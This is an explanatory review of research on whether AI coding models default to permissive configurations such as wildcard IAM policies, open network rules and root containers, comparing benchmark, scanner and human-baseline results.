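# Do coding models default toward permissive configurations, and why?

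## What is a permissive configuration, and when is it a default?

A permissive configuration is a setting that allows more access, or checks less, than the task needs. One example is a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read when only one program needs to. Another is a database that accepts connections from every address when its only client runs in the same data centre. Engineers have long made such settings themselves. They now leave much of this work to coding models, which are large language models that write software and its configuration files, and to coding agents, which are coding models that read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. A person who asks for "a database for my app" seldom mentions who should be able to reach it. The model then either writes an access setting or leaves it out, and either choice affects security.

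### Least privilege and denial by default

Engineers judge access settings against least privilege, the principle that a program or person gets only the access its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set it out in 1975 in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *CSE 127* for a university course. They argued mainly that least privilege limits the damage a program can do in an accident. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone later suspects misuse. They also recommended "fail-safe defaults", an idea they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should deny access unless someone has granted it, so that an object nobody has thought about stays closed.

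Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, follows this rule. Its identity and access management system, IAM, checks every request against the applicable policies, which list which actions an identity (a person or a program) may perform on which resources, sometimes under conditions. According to AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, AWS automatically denies a request that no policy allows, and a statement that forbids an action overrides any that allows it. Policies may contain the wildcard `*`, which stands for every action or every resource when used alone. After a prefix, as in `iam:Get*`, it stands for every name that begins with that prefix.

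Many teams define their cloud systems using infrastructure as code, which means they write text files, such as Terraform files, and a tool creates the resources from them. Language models can write these files as readily as they write programs. If a file makes a storage bucket public, the bucket is public as soon as the tool has run.

### An upload function, narrow and broad

*IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS tool that derives IAM policies from source code. The paper illustrates the tool with a small function that takes a file name and some content from a web request and stores them in a bucket, a named container of files in AWS's storage service, S3. The bucket encrypts its contents with a key from a separate service, the Key Management Service (KMS).

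The function needs permission to store an object, `s3:PutObject`. It also needs `kms:GenerateDataKey`, because S3 fetches an encryption key on the function's behalf. Nothing in the function's code hints at this second permission, so a developer who simply lists the calls in the code will leave it out, and the upload will fail. A narrow policy, in outline, looks like this:

```
Allow  s3:PutObject         on  every object in the bucket "team-uploads"
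Allow  kms:GenerateDataKey  on  that bucket's key,
                            if  the call comes through S3
```

The broad version fits on one line:

```
Allow  *  on  *
```

Under the broad policy, the function can upload files, but it can also delete every file in the account, read other teams' databases and create new administrators. A narrower policy can still be too permissive, because actions, resources and conditions can each be too broad independently of the others. A policy can specify the right action but apply it to `arn:aws:s3:::*/*`, which matches any object in any bucket, or specify the right bucket but allow every S3 action on it. It can also omit the condition, which lets the function request encryption keys directly.

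Suppose the function grows into a small web service. A web page calls it, a database table records who uploaded what, the code contacts a partner's server, and the team packages everything in a container (a program bundled with what it needs to run). Each addition comes with a setting that can be narrow or broad.

| Setting | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| IAM policy | Two actions, one bucket, one key, one condition | `*` on `*` |
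| Inbound network rule for the database | `203.0.113.0/24`, the 256 addresses of one office | `0.0.0.0/0`, every IPv4 address |
| Cross-origin rule for the web API | `https://app.example.com` | `*`, every website |
| TLS certificate verification | On | Off, e.g. `verify=False` in Python |
| Container user | An account without special rights | `root`, the administrator |
| Row-level database rule | The row's `user_id` matches the signed-in user | `true`, every row |

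The network rule belongs to what AWS calls a security group, a firewall around a machine or database. Each rule specifies a protocol, a range of ports and a source. The source can be a single address, a range of addresses or another security group. The last option lets a rule admit traffic from the web servers without listing their addresses.

Under cross-origin rules, a browser normally stops a script on one website from reading responses from another website's API, the interface through which programs call a service. The API's owner can exempt particular sites, and `*` exempts every site. Browsers reject `*` for requests that carry login cookies, so a developer who needs those requests may have the server echo back whichever origin called it. This is more permissive than `*` because it also lets every site read the responses to requests with cookies.

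TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and a TLS certificate lets a program check that it has reached the right server. With verification off, bystanders still can't read the traffic, but the program may be sending it to an impostor. The container user matters because an attacker who takes over a program running as `root` has administrator rights inside the container from the start.

Row-level rules control which rows of a table each user can see or change. *Row Level Security*, from the PostgreSQL hosting service Supabase, compares such a rule to a filter that the database adds to every query. Alice's query returns only her own uploads under the narrow rule, but returns everybody's under `using (true)`.

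Each of the broad entries is appropriate somewhere. AWS's *Security group rules* gives the example of a public website behind a load balancer, which spreads visitors' requests over several web servers. The load balancer should accept web traffic from `0.0.0.0/0`, because visitors may come from anywhere. The web servers should accept traffic only from the load balancer, and the database only from the web servers. Similarly, `using (true)` is a sensible rule for reading a public list of announcements. Whether a setting is permissive depends on the task, so its text alone is often not enough to tell.

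### Why the broad version works and nothing breaks

In a system that denies access by default, a missing permission causes an error but a surplus one doesn't, so a developer who wants an upload to work the first time has a reason to write a broad policy. Writing a narrow one takes knowledge that is hard to get. Filieri and colleagues list four kinds: the exact name of the action behind each call, the dependencies between services, the format of each resource's name, and the conditions that limit the permission. AWS has more than 20,000 actions across over 400 services. It offers 1,473 ready-made policies as a starting point and advises customers to narrow them later, but developers often attach an administrator policy or a pair of wildcards and put off narrowing it indefinitely.

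The other settings follow the same pattern. A rule for `0.0.0.0/0` admits the developer's laptop both at home and in the office. A cross-origin `*` allows requests from both the test site and the live site. Turning off certificate verification removes every certificate error, including the harmless ones from a test server. A process running as `root` can write to any directory in the container.

Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that excess access is hard to notice because normal use does not include attempts to take improper paths. Users quickly notice a mistake that blocks legitimate access, but a mistake that allows too much may go unnoticed. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) observe in *Multiview* that users tell system administrators when a request fails but rarely when a permission is excessive, so administrators may discover the excess only after an attacker has used it. They cite an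 earlier study in which administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of the cases where they resolved a wrongful denial.

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a web server could not open a page because its account lacked permission to pass through a folder higher up. Granting the account passage through that one folder would restore the page. Administrators often made everything from the home directory downward readable, writable and executable by everyone instead (`chmod 777`, applied recursively), which also worked and was commonly suggested on online forums. In a small study, Shen and colleagues gave 20 participants five real problems of this kind, and 44.0% of the fixes were insecure. The share fell to 2.0% when a diagnostic tool showed the possible changes and what each would expose.

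Ordinary software tests do little to correct the imbalance because they mostly check that permitted actions succeed. A test for excess access has to try something that should fail. Supabase therefore tells developers to write tests for every table that try to read and change the data as a signed-out visitor and as a signed-in stranger. When a row-level rule filters out a row, the database returns an empty result instead of an error, so even a rule that is too narrow shows up only as missing data.

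### Opened access, missing protection and coding flaws

Studies of generated configurations often count opened access and missing protections together, though the two have different explanations. Opened access is a setting the model wrote that lets more in, such as a firewall rule admitting every internet address, or that removes a check, such as a line that switches off certificate verification. A missing protection is a safeguard the model did not add, such as logging or encryption with a customer's own key. A file with thirty missing protections may just be short, and may not have opened any access.

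The distinction between opened access and a missing protection is based on what the model wrote, not on which is more harmful. A database table without row-level rules is a missing protection, but it can be as open as any firewall rule. Supabase's automatic checker reports such a table as an error, and Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public* explains that if the table is accessible through Supabase's web interface, anyone who knows the project's address can read, change or delete its rows. Opened access is still more direct evidence of whether models lean toward permissive settings, because the model wrote a broader value when it could have written a narrower one. A model may leave out a protection for other reasons, such as because the user wanted brevity or the platform usually supplies the safeguard.

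A permissive configuration differs from an ordinary coding flaw. In SQL injection, for example, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and an attacker types text that the database then executes. The developer never intended this, and fixing it takes no legitimate access away from anyone. A permissive configuration does what its text states, and tightening it may remove access that someone legitimately needs. A reviewer can usually recognise an injection flaw by reading the code, but judging an open port requires some knowledge of who is supposed to connect. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026), a benchmark of generated infrastructure as code, makes a similar distinction, treating configuration security as a matter of defaults rather than of the path a program takes through its instructions. How often models write vulnerable application code is therefore weak evidence of how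 often they write permissive configurations.

### What counts as a default

A default is the setting a model chooses when the request doesn't specify one. To observe a default, a researcher needs a functional-only prompt, which describes what the system should do without asking for a secure or insecure setting. A prompt that asks for a virtual machine with an open port for remote login, or for a private storage bucket, tests only whether the model follows instructions.

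Shaw's benchmark shows how easily a requested configuration can be mistaken for a default. Its first preprint described the 100 deployment tasks as functional-only, but Lokesh Chauhan, a researcher with no previous connection to the project, examined the released files and found that most of the prompts specified a security state. In Shaw's corrected count, 52 prompts specify an insecure state, 33 a protective one and 15 neither. Chauhan's own count is 49, 41 and 10, and the two classifications agree on 75 of the 100 prompts. They differ mainly on complex tasks that combine protective and insecure elements, such as private endpoints next to a public load balancer. Two careful readers can therefore disagree about whether a prompt specified a security state.

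A prompt can also specify one setting and leave another open. Filieri and colleagues asked a model for a policy that would let an application run, and in one variant they told it to put a wildcard in the resource field. In that variant, the list of actions is still evidence of the model's default because the prompt left it open, but the wildcards in the resource field are not.

The model's default is distinct from the platform's default, which applies when a file leaves a setting out. Platform defaults vary in how permissive they are, even within one product. A new AWS security group admits no inbound traffic and allows all outbound traffic. A container normally runs as `root` unless its build file names another user. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a new table has no row-level rules, so anyone with access to the table has access to all its rows. If the owner turns on row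 security without writing a rule, ordinary users see no rows.

Platform defaults also change over time. Supabase used to make every new table in a database's public section reachable by default through its Data API, an automatically generated web interface. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) announced that new tables would stay unreachable until someone explicitly granted access. The company began to make this the standard for new projects on May 30, 2026, and scheduled it for existing projects on October 30. One of its reasons was that AI agents and scripts now create tables too, often without human review. The same database file could therefore produce an open table in April and an unreachable one on a new project in the summer. A study that deploys generated files thus measures the model and the platform together, while one that only reads the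 files has to assume what each omission will mean.

### Three yardsticks for "too broad"

Calling a setting too broad requires a baseline. Researchers have used the narrowest setting that works, the settings human engineers write, and the fixed rules of a scanner.

The smallest setting that works is closest to least privilege. Filieri and colleagues call a policy sufficient if the application runs under it without a permission error. They find the minimal policy by removing actions from a sufficient one until removing any more would make the application fail. The overpermissioning factor is the number of actions a policy allows divided by the number in that minimal policy. For the upload function, their tool writes a policy with seven actions. If `s3:PutObject` and `kms:GenerateDataKey` are enough, the factor is 7 divided by 2, or 3.5. Replacing the bucket's name with a wildcard doesn't change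 the factor, because it ignores resources and conditions. The minimal policy also covers only the parts of the program that the test run used.

With human practice as the baseline, we can ask the more practical question of whether a team takes on more risk with a model than without one. But the human configurations may themselves be too permissive. In a chatbot application that Filieri and colleagues tested, the developers' policy for the upload component allowed 88 actions, yet the component ran equally well under generated policies that allowed a median of 36. Comparable human work can also be hard to find. Shaw used 634 human-written templates, many of them teaching examples, and none of their authors had been given the benchmark's tasks.

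A scanner is a program, such as Checkov, Trivy or KICS, that checks configuration files against fixed security rules. Larger files tend to produce more findings, so researchers often report finding density, which is the number of findings divided by the number of resources a file declares. Scanners don't take the task into account, so a finding shows that a file breaks a rule but does not prove that anyone could exploit it. The total also combines settings that open access with protections that are missing, and it varies by scanner. On the same generated files, Trivy reported about 23% fewer findings than either Checkov or KICS.

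Expert judgement may not be a reliable alternative. When three cloud-security practitioners rated a sample of Shaw's tasks, they agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether a task posed a meaningful security decision (Fleiss' kappa of 0.059, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

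## What do models configure when the request does not mention security?

When researchers' requests don't mention security, models nearly always write configuration files that fail a security scan. These failure rates are weaker evidence of permissive settings than they seem, because most scans count missing protections together with settings that open access.

### Terraform files under three wordings

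In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models to write Terraform files for 17 AWS tasks. Nine of the tasks concern storage buckets and encryption keys, and eight concern private networks inside AWS. The researchers drew the tasks from IaC-Eval, a public set of 458 infrastructure requests, and kept only those that six language models all judged relevant to security. Because security settings matter in every task, the results probably overstate the failure rate for everyday requests.

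Each task came in three wordings. The first only described the system to build. The second added general advice to encrypt data, block public access and use TLS. The third listed the scanners' rules by identifier, along with the attributes each rule requires. Vargas and colleagues ran every wording with and without a worked example, five times each, producing 3,570 files. The worked example was a secure configuration, so half of the requests with the first wording still showed the model a secure file. The example made little difference, changing the number of passes by no more than four for any given wording.

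Checkov and Trivy scanned only the files that Terraform accepted as valid. A file passed Checkov if no rule failed, and passed Trivy if no rule of medium or higher severity failed. The comparison covers tasks for which a model wrote at least one valid file under every wording.

| Model | Valid files (detailed wording) | Checkov passes: none / general / detailed | Trivy passes: none / general / detailed |
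|---|---|---|---|
| "Claude Opus 4" | 134 | 0 / 4 / 31 | 4 / 105 / 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 5 / 78 / 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 51 / 24 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 121 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 82 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 6 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 14 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Magicoder 7B | 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The row labelled Claude Opus 4 came from the endpoint `claude-opus-4-5`, so it describes Opus 4.5, a later model. (In the conference version of the paper, Vargas and colleagues give its middle Trivy count as 102 instead of 105.)

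When the prompt did not mention security, the three large closed models wrote no files that passed Checkov and between two and five each that passed Trivy. Adding one sentence of general security advice raised Claude's Trivy passes from 4 to 105 and Gemini's from 5 to 78, so these models could write stricter files but seldom did unprompted. With the detailed security wording, 23.1% of Claude's files passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy.

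GPT-5.4, by contrast, fell from 51 Trivy passes under general advice to 24 under the detailed wording. Vargas and colleagues attribute the drop to encrypted log storage, which GPT-5.4 added in response to the longer list of rules. The new resources depended on one another in ways that Trivy could not resolve, so the files failed. Twenty of the 24 remaining passes came from three simple storage tasks. The drop more likely reflects GPT-5.4's difficulty with a more complex file than a shift to more permissive settings.

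Changing the wording made little difference to the four small open models' results. WizardCoder wrote valid Terraform 77.8% of the time, close to the large models' rate, but never passed Checkov. Vargas and colleagues think that models of this size have trouble following long instructions. A third of CodeLlama's answers were also cut off at its length limit.

In a second round, each model received the raw scanner reports on its own files and had one chance to revise them. The share of GPT-5.4's valid files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4% across all wordings, and WizardCoder's rose from 0.5% to 42.1%. Pass rates rose less on Checkov, from 8.5% to 20.8% for Claude, from 0.5% to 10.0% for Gemini and from 0.5% to 2.8% for GPT-5.4. Trivy's reports tend to name one resource and one problem, which a model can fix by editing that resource, whereas many Checkov rules require additional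 resources such as keys and logs.

The shares of Claude's and Gemini's files that passed Trivy fell after the revision, by 7.1 and 3.9 percentage points. Vargas and colleagues say this happened because 64 of Claude's files and 60 of Gemini's had already passed both scanners and were left out of the second round. That can't be right for Gemini, since only about two of its 401 files had passed Checkov. More likely, some revised files were no longer valid Terraform and weren't counted. None of WizardCoder's files had passed Checkov, yet its number of valid files fell from 397 to 171 between the rounds. The before and after figures therefore cover different sets of files, so the gains are approximate.

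### Which rules the files fail

An all-or-nothing pass rate falls quickly as the number of rules grows. If 15 rules apply to a file and it has an independent 90% chance of satisfying each one, its chance of passing is 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 21%. A single rule that hardly any file satisfies can bring the rate close to zero, even if files satisfy all the others.

Checkov has rules of this sort. Under the detailed wording, the seven models wrote 646 valid files, and the most frequent failures were:

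- event notifications (583 failures), which send a message when something happens in a bucket, such as the arrival of a new object;
- cross-region replication (534 failures), which keeps a second copy of a bucket's contents in another part of the world;
- flow logs (229 failures), which record the traffic in a private network.

All of these are missing protections. Without them, a team may notice an intrusion late or lose data in a regional outage, but their absence doesn't give anyone access. It is also debatable whether every bucket should have them. Replication costs money, and a bucket for temporary files doesn't need it. A configuration file could follow least privilege perfectly and still fail Checkov because it lacks a notification.

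These counts come from requests that listed the rules, and the evidence is less direct for requests with no security wording. Far more files passed Trivy when the request included the general advice, which mentioned encryption, public access and TLS, so most of the earlier files probably failed because they left those safeguards out. A missing block on public access seems much more likely to expose a resource than a missing flow log, but whether it does depends on how AWS handles the missing setting.

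AWS made two of these safeguards automatic in 2023. It now encrypts every new object in S3 and blocks public access to every new bucket unless the owner turns the block off. A Terraform file that declares a bucket and sets nothing else therefore produces a private, encrypted bucket, though a scanner that reads only the file may report both settings as missing. Declaring the public access block in the file still has some value, because Terraform will restore it at the next run if someone has removed it. Customers still have to configure flow logs, replication, notifications and any bucket policy that refuses unencrypted connections.

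By contrast, a model has opened access when its file turns the block off and attaches a policy that lets anyone read the bucket. Both kinds of file fail the scan, so a model that writes only one kind has the same pass rate as a model that writes only the other.

Severity ratings give a slightly better idea of what the failures are. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, gave all 458 IaC-Eval requests to 11 models. Each model saw three worked examples and had up to five attempts to produce a valid file, with the error messages shown after each failed attempt. The resulting files typically failed five to fifteen Checkov rules. Roughly 70% of the failures were low severity or informational, 7% to 11% were high severity depending on the model, and none were critical. Models that declared more resources also failed more rules. GPT-5-mini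 had 3,925 failures in total, while CodeLlama 7B, a much weaker, older model, had 2,227.

The findings in Shaw's benchmark were more severe. Trivy and KICS assigned a severity to 24,786 of them, rating 18% high or critical and half low or informational. However, more than half of Shaw's prompts asked for an insecure state, which may well have raised the share of severe findings. Severity also doesn't separate the two kinds of fault, since a scanner can rate an unencrypted database as highly as an open port.

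### IOActive's 730 requests

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), from the security consultancy IOActive, describes a wider test. Flood gave 730 prompts to 27 systems: 23 bare models and three coding applications, one of them in two versions. The prompts span 27 programming and configuration languages, contain no security terms, and imitate messages developers type at work. Flood wrote them to cover more than 200 kinds of vulnerability, so this set also leans towards risky tasks. Automatic detectors gave each answer two points for adequate security controls, one for incomplete controls and none for an exploitable flaw. A system's score is its share of the possible points.

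Infrastructure and deployment code was secure much less often than the rest (40.5% against 60.8%). The secure rate was 45.7% for cloud databases and 23.3% for containers. Flood counts 97.8% of Dockerfiles, the build files for containers, as vulnerable (396 of 405), along with 71.8% of Terraform files (310 of 432) and 46.0% of JavaScript files.

The figures by file type seem to include partly secure files among the vulnerable ones. Across all languages, the files listed as vulnerable add up to 48% of the 19,710, while Flood elsewhere reports that about a third are fully vulnerable and 52.6% are fully secure. If so, the 97.8% means that nearly all Dockerfiles lacked at least one control the detector looked for, not that an attacker could break into nearly all of them.

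The weakness also varies within infrastructure. Vulnerability rates averaged 57.5% for containers, build pipelines and serverless functions, but 5.7% for API gateways, messaging systems and service meshes, which carry traffic between a company's own programs. Flood suspects that public code contains many good examples of authentication between services and few of hardened deployments. If so, models would lean towards open settings only in the parts of infrastructure where good examples are rare.

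The most familiar fault in container configuration is running as `root`, which a model can cause by leaving the `USER` line out of a Dockerfile. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), an analysis of security problems in published research software, treats the missing line as a mild issue on its own, because most containers never face an attack that would exploit it. It becomes serious when the program in the container handles untrusted content. In one example, a web crawler's container also had write access to a folder on the host machine and a connection to the host's display. A malicious page that exploited a bug in the crawler's browser would have run its code as `root`. A detector that checks only for the missing line would rate this crawler the same as a harmless batch job.

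Flood's results for cloud databases in Terraform also mix the two kinds of fault. The failing files exposed databases to the internet, used weak credentials or disabled encryption. Exposing a database to the internet is clearly opened access, but the study puts all three faults in one category.

### The same model inside a coding application

Many people use a model through an application that adds its own instructions and tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% in Flood's test when called directly and 78.7% inside the Codex app. With an added "security skill", a packaged set of security instructions, it reached 83.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% to 63.4% inside Claude Code. Scores for models called directly may therefore understate how well the models perform for many users.

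The developer's request was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the application, though Flood did not establish which part of the application produced it. Hidden instructions or extra steps in which the model checks its output could explain it. The published gains also cover all 730 prompts together, so we can't tell from them whether the applications wrote narrower network rules or mostly better application code.

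Asking a bare model for security had weaker and less consistent effects. Flood tested nine models with six levels of prompting, from no mention of security to a request that the model review and fix its own output. Adding "write secure code" raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 55.9% to 61.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 55.3% to 59.1%, but lowered the scores of the other seven models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o Mini reached their highest scores, 59.0% each, when the prompt included examples of secure and insecure code. CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder scored highest when the prompt didn't mention security.

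The Terraform study, where general advice produced a jump, measured something different, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. Trivy checks a short list of settings in a bucket or network, and the advice named several of them, so a model that followed it could turn a failing file into a passing one. Flood's detectors cover hundreds of weaknesses, most of them unrelated to configuration, and three generic words give a model little to act on.

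A model's default can also vary between runs. Flood ran 20 models five times on the same prompts with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 1.0. In 13.8% of the tests, a model got full marks in one run and zero in another because it included the decisive protection only some of the time. Average scores over all prompts varied by about 6.7 percentage points between runs. The default for a single request is therefore a probability of choosing each setting, and a study that generates one file per prompt samples it only once.

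### Why small old models rank so high

Among the bare models, larger and newer ones do not always rank higher. StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters, ranks first at 62.8%. CodeLlama 34B (60.4%) beats GPT-5.4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo (57.2%) beats Claude Opus 4.6. Flood concludes that training data and safety tuning matter more for security than size or reasoning ability.

Incomplete answers may have scored better than they deserved in Flood's test, because his detectors read the code without running it, and a program that does little leaves them little to flag. In Shaw's benchmark, Microsoft's small model Phi-3 had the fewest findings because it declared almost no infrastructure that the scanners could parse. Per declared resource, it was the worst model in the test. The failure counts of Hase and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since the two oldest open models had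 the fewest failures. When Vargas and colleagues scanned only valid files and required a clean result, the small open models scored near zero. Incomplete answers would explain Flood's ranking, but nobody has tested this on his files.

Flood's figures are also inconsistent. The report gives the average score as 58.9%, 58.1% and 59.8% in different places, and the share of fully vulnerable samples as both 31.6% and 34.3%. Its table of security domains adds up to 477 prompts instead of 730. For Rust, the vulnerable share is about 15% in one passage and 39.0% in another. Differences of a point or two between models are therefore not worth interpreting. The 20-point gap between infrastructure and other code and the gain from the Codex app are both too large for these inconsistencies to explain.

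### Counts for single settings

Counting individual settings would help show whether models open up access. A few studies allow this, though most have small samples.

Shaw reports the largest count for network rules. Of his 38,803 findings, 4,554 involve networking, the largest named category, followed by identity and access management (2,849), logging (2,149) and encryption (2,140). The remaining 27,111 fit no category. Overly open inbound rules are a leading fault within networking, but many of the prompts asked for them. In the simpler tasks, prompts that requested an insecure state produced 73.2% of all findings. Shaw declines to draw a conclusion about defaults from the few prompts that left security unspecified.

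Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave nine open-weight models neutral requests for 31 programming tasks, including the cross-origin settings of a web API in Python, JavaScript and Go. The narrower setting was more common, at least for this task. Of the 41 answers to the cross-origin tasks, 71% named a specific origin and 32% contained the wildcard `*`. Rashidi's table shows the wildcard in 25% of answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow, although his text reverses the comparison.

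The two shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained both. Rashidi's detectors search for text patterns, so they can match one setting in an answer's code and another in a comment. One model, North Mini Code, advised the developer in a comment to restrict the API's origins in production, then opened the API to every origin in the code directly below.

A second result in Rashidi's pages goes against a general permissive lean. Spring, a widely used Java framework, rejects forged requests by default, and developers often turn this protection off to get rid of an error. None of the 12 model answers that set up a login with Spring turned it off.

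Some studies count a missing setting as a fault even when leaving it out is the strict choice. Singh et al. (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, had Google Antigravity, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex write login code under four kinds of prompt, and checked whether the code configured a cross-origin policy. None of the tools ever configured one, and the study counted every case against them. But browsers block cross-origin access by default, so a server with no policy is already as strict as possible about it. A tool that added `*` would have been more permissive and might have scored better.

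Debug mode is a setting that developers use while building a program and should turn off before release. In Flask, a Python framework for web applications, it can let a visitor run code on the server. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) lists Flask's debug mode among the most frequent flaws in generated code for search filters, checkout pages and account registration. Rashidi's detector for debug mode found no cases in the answers it applied to. The two results come from different models and prompts, and they suggest that whether a model enables debug mode depends on what it is building.

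Models can also include an access check that gives almost no protection. Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* describes how a security engineer asked ChatGPT and Claude in 2024 for a Windows machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with remote login. Both wrote an administrator password directly into the Terraform file, and only Claude added a reminder to change it. The engineer warned that other users would probably receive the same passwords. More recently, Rashidi found a hard-coded client secret in 36% of the model answers to the tasks where he looked for one, and a hard-coded application key in 50%. He attributes this to models having to deliver a program that is ready to run, so they fill in every value, including those that a person answering on a forum would leave blank.

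There is little evidence on encryption in transit. Apple's iOS requires apps to use encrypted connections unless the developer writes an exception, and Flood's detectors found such an exception in 75.9% of 54 tests. This is one of the few high rates in his study that clearly concern opened access, because the model removed a check. But the 54 tests amount to only two prompts, each run on 27 systems. In another test, which used a single prompt, about half of the systems set up connections between programs without TLS. Neither result measures how often models turn off certificate verification in ordinary client code.

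There is also no separate count of containers that run as `root`, because the container scores combine this fault with others. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a review from November 2026, lists unrestricted network access, excessive IAM permissions and containers running as `root` among the typical faults of generated files. It describes evaluating such files as they are generated as an open research challenge. The newest models in the measurements above are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The measurements don't include the leading models of late 2026, whose defaults may be more or less permissive.

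## Are models more permissive than human engineers?

Engineers also leave ports open and grant broad permissions, so to judge whether it would do better writing the files itself, a team needs scans of human files made with the same tools, not just a model's failure rate. Shaw made this comparison in his benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, and found about three and a half times as many scanner findings per resource in generated files as in human files of similar size. This is fairly good evidence that generated files break more rules, but much weaker evidence that models allow more access, because most of the prompts specified a security state and fewer than a fifth of the findings concern network or identity settings.

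### How GenIaC-SecBench works

One of the tested models drafted the benchmark's 100 deployment tasks. Sixty are simple tasks involving a single service, and 40 are complex ones that combine networks, identities, databases and monitoring. They cover AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Most require Terraform, and the rest require AWS CloudFormation, Azure ARM templates or Kubernetes files.

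Shaw tested nine models from six companies, some in more than one reasoning mode, making 12 configurations. Shaw instructed each model to act as a senior cloud infrastructure engineer and write production-ready code. These instructions did not mention security, though many of the tasks did. Four of the 1,200 responses exceeded the model's output limit, which left 1,196 files. Shaw scanned these files and 634 human-written templates with Checkov, Trivy and KICS, using the same settings for both groups. If a scanner is too strict about something, it is equally strict with both.

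### Why the files have to match in size

Shaw measures finding density by dividing the combined findings of all three scanners by the number of resources. This is meant to make large and small files comparable, but the human files show that it doesn't. Human files that declare one resource average 4.51 findings per resource, while those that declare twenty or more average 1.10.

If a model wrote exactly like these engineers but produced only large files, it would average 1.10 findings per resource, compared with the human average of 2.66, and would look more than twice as careful as the engineers. If it produced only one-resource files, its average would be 1.7 times the human one. File size also skews the comparison in the real data. On complex tasks, the median file from Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 0.49 findings per resource, about half the human median of 1.00, but complex generated files declare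 around 50 resources on average and human files about five.

Large files probably have lower densities because they contain many minor resources that few rules cover, such as the link between a network and its routing table. Some protections in Terraform are also separate resources. Blocking public access to a bucket, for example, removes a finding and adds a resource, and both changes lower the file's density.

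Shaw therefore compared generated and human files within six size groups.

| Resources in the file | Generated density relative to human |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

Every configuration averaged between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density across the groups. Shaw takes this narrow range as a sign that the cause is something the companies share, and suggests public code in their training data. He also points out that the gap is widest in small files, which people are least likely to review carefully because something like a five-line bucket definition looks obviously correct.

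### What drives the headline figure

The pooled ratio of 3.50 is higher than five of the six ratios in the table. A weighted average of the six can reach 3.50 only if one-resource files make up at least 44% of the weight, so the pooled ratio depends heavily on the smallest files.

Shaw's resource counts are also least reliable in this group. His parser found an average of 0.90 resources in generated CloudFormation files and 1.15 in generated Kubernetes files, against 23.17 in Terraform files. He acknowledges that it missed many resources in the first two formats, so he warns against comparing densities across formats. But the miscount also affects the size matching. If the parser counts only one resource in a CloudFormation template that has thirty, the template is placed in the one-resource group with the findings from all thirty. The pooled comparison covers 999 generated files, but only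 956 of the benchmark's files are Terraform or ARM, so at least 43 must come from the undercounted formats. The number is probably much higher, because most of Phi-3's files had no countable resources and were excluded.

Terraform files provide a rough check on the 3.5 ratio. Generated ones average 4.60 findings per resource and human-written ones 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7 without matching files by size. The generated files are larger on average, which should lower their findings per resource, so the size-matched ratio may well be higher. The gap therefore seems real, but 3.5 may overstate it.

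Matching on size also does not control for resource type. Scanners have many rules for storage buckets and few for, say, domain name records, so two one-resource files can differ several-fold in findings just because one declares a bucket. Shaw designed the simple tasks as security decisions, so they probably involve resources with many scanner rules more often than the human templates do.

### Prompts that asked for an insecure setting

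By Shaw's count, more than half of the 100 prompts asked for an insecure state, and only 15 specified function alone. The insecure requests are concentrated in the simple tasks, where they account for 43 of the 60 prompts. When a model follows such a request, the result counts as a finding, but the people who wrote the human templates received no such requests. To that extent, the two sets of files aren't comparable.

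The same problem has arisen in tests of application code. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports that a follow-up analysis of CyberSecEval, a widely used set of security tests from Meta, found that some prompts could only be satisfied with insecure code. The analysts released a version without those prompts.

Shaw kept his prompts and reported the size-matched ratio for each kind, using both his own classification and Chauhan's.

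| What the prompt specified | Shaw's classification | Chauhan's classification |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.72 times (543 files) | 3.73 times (532 files) |
| A protective state | 2.39 times (307 files) | 3.38 times (362 files) |
| Function only | 4.01 times (149 files) | 2.50 times (103 files) |
| All prompts | 3.50 times | 3.50 times |

Only prompts that specify function and leave security open can reveal a default, and the result for these prompts depends on who labeled them. Relative to humans, models do worst on them under Shaw's labels and best under Chauhan's. The group is also too small to settle the question, with about a dozen files or fewer per configuration. Shaw therefore calls for a new set of prompts that specify function alone.

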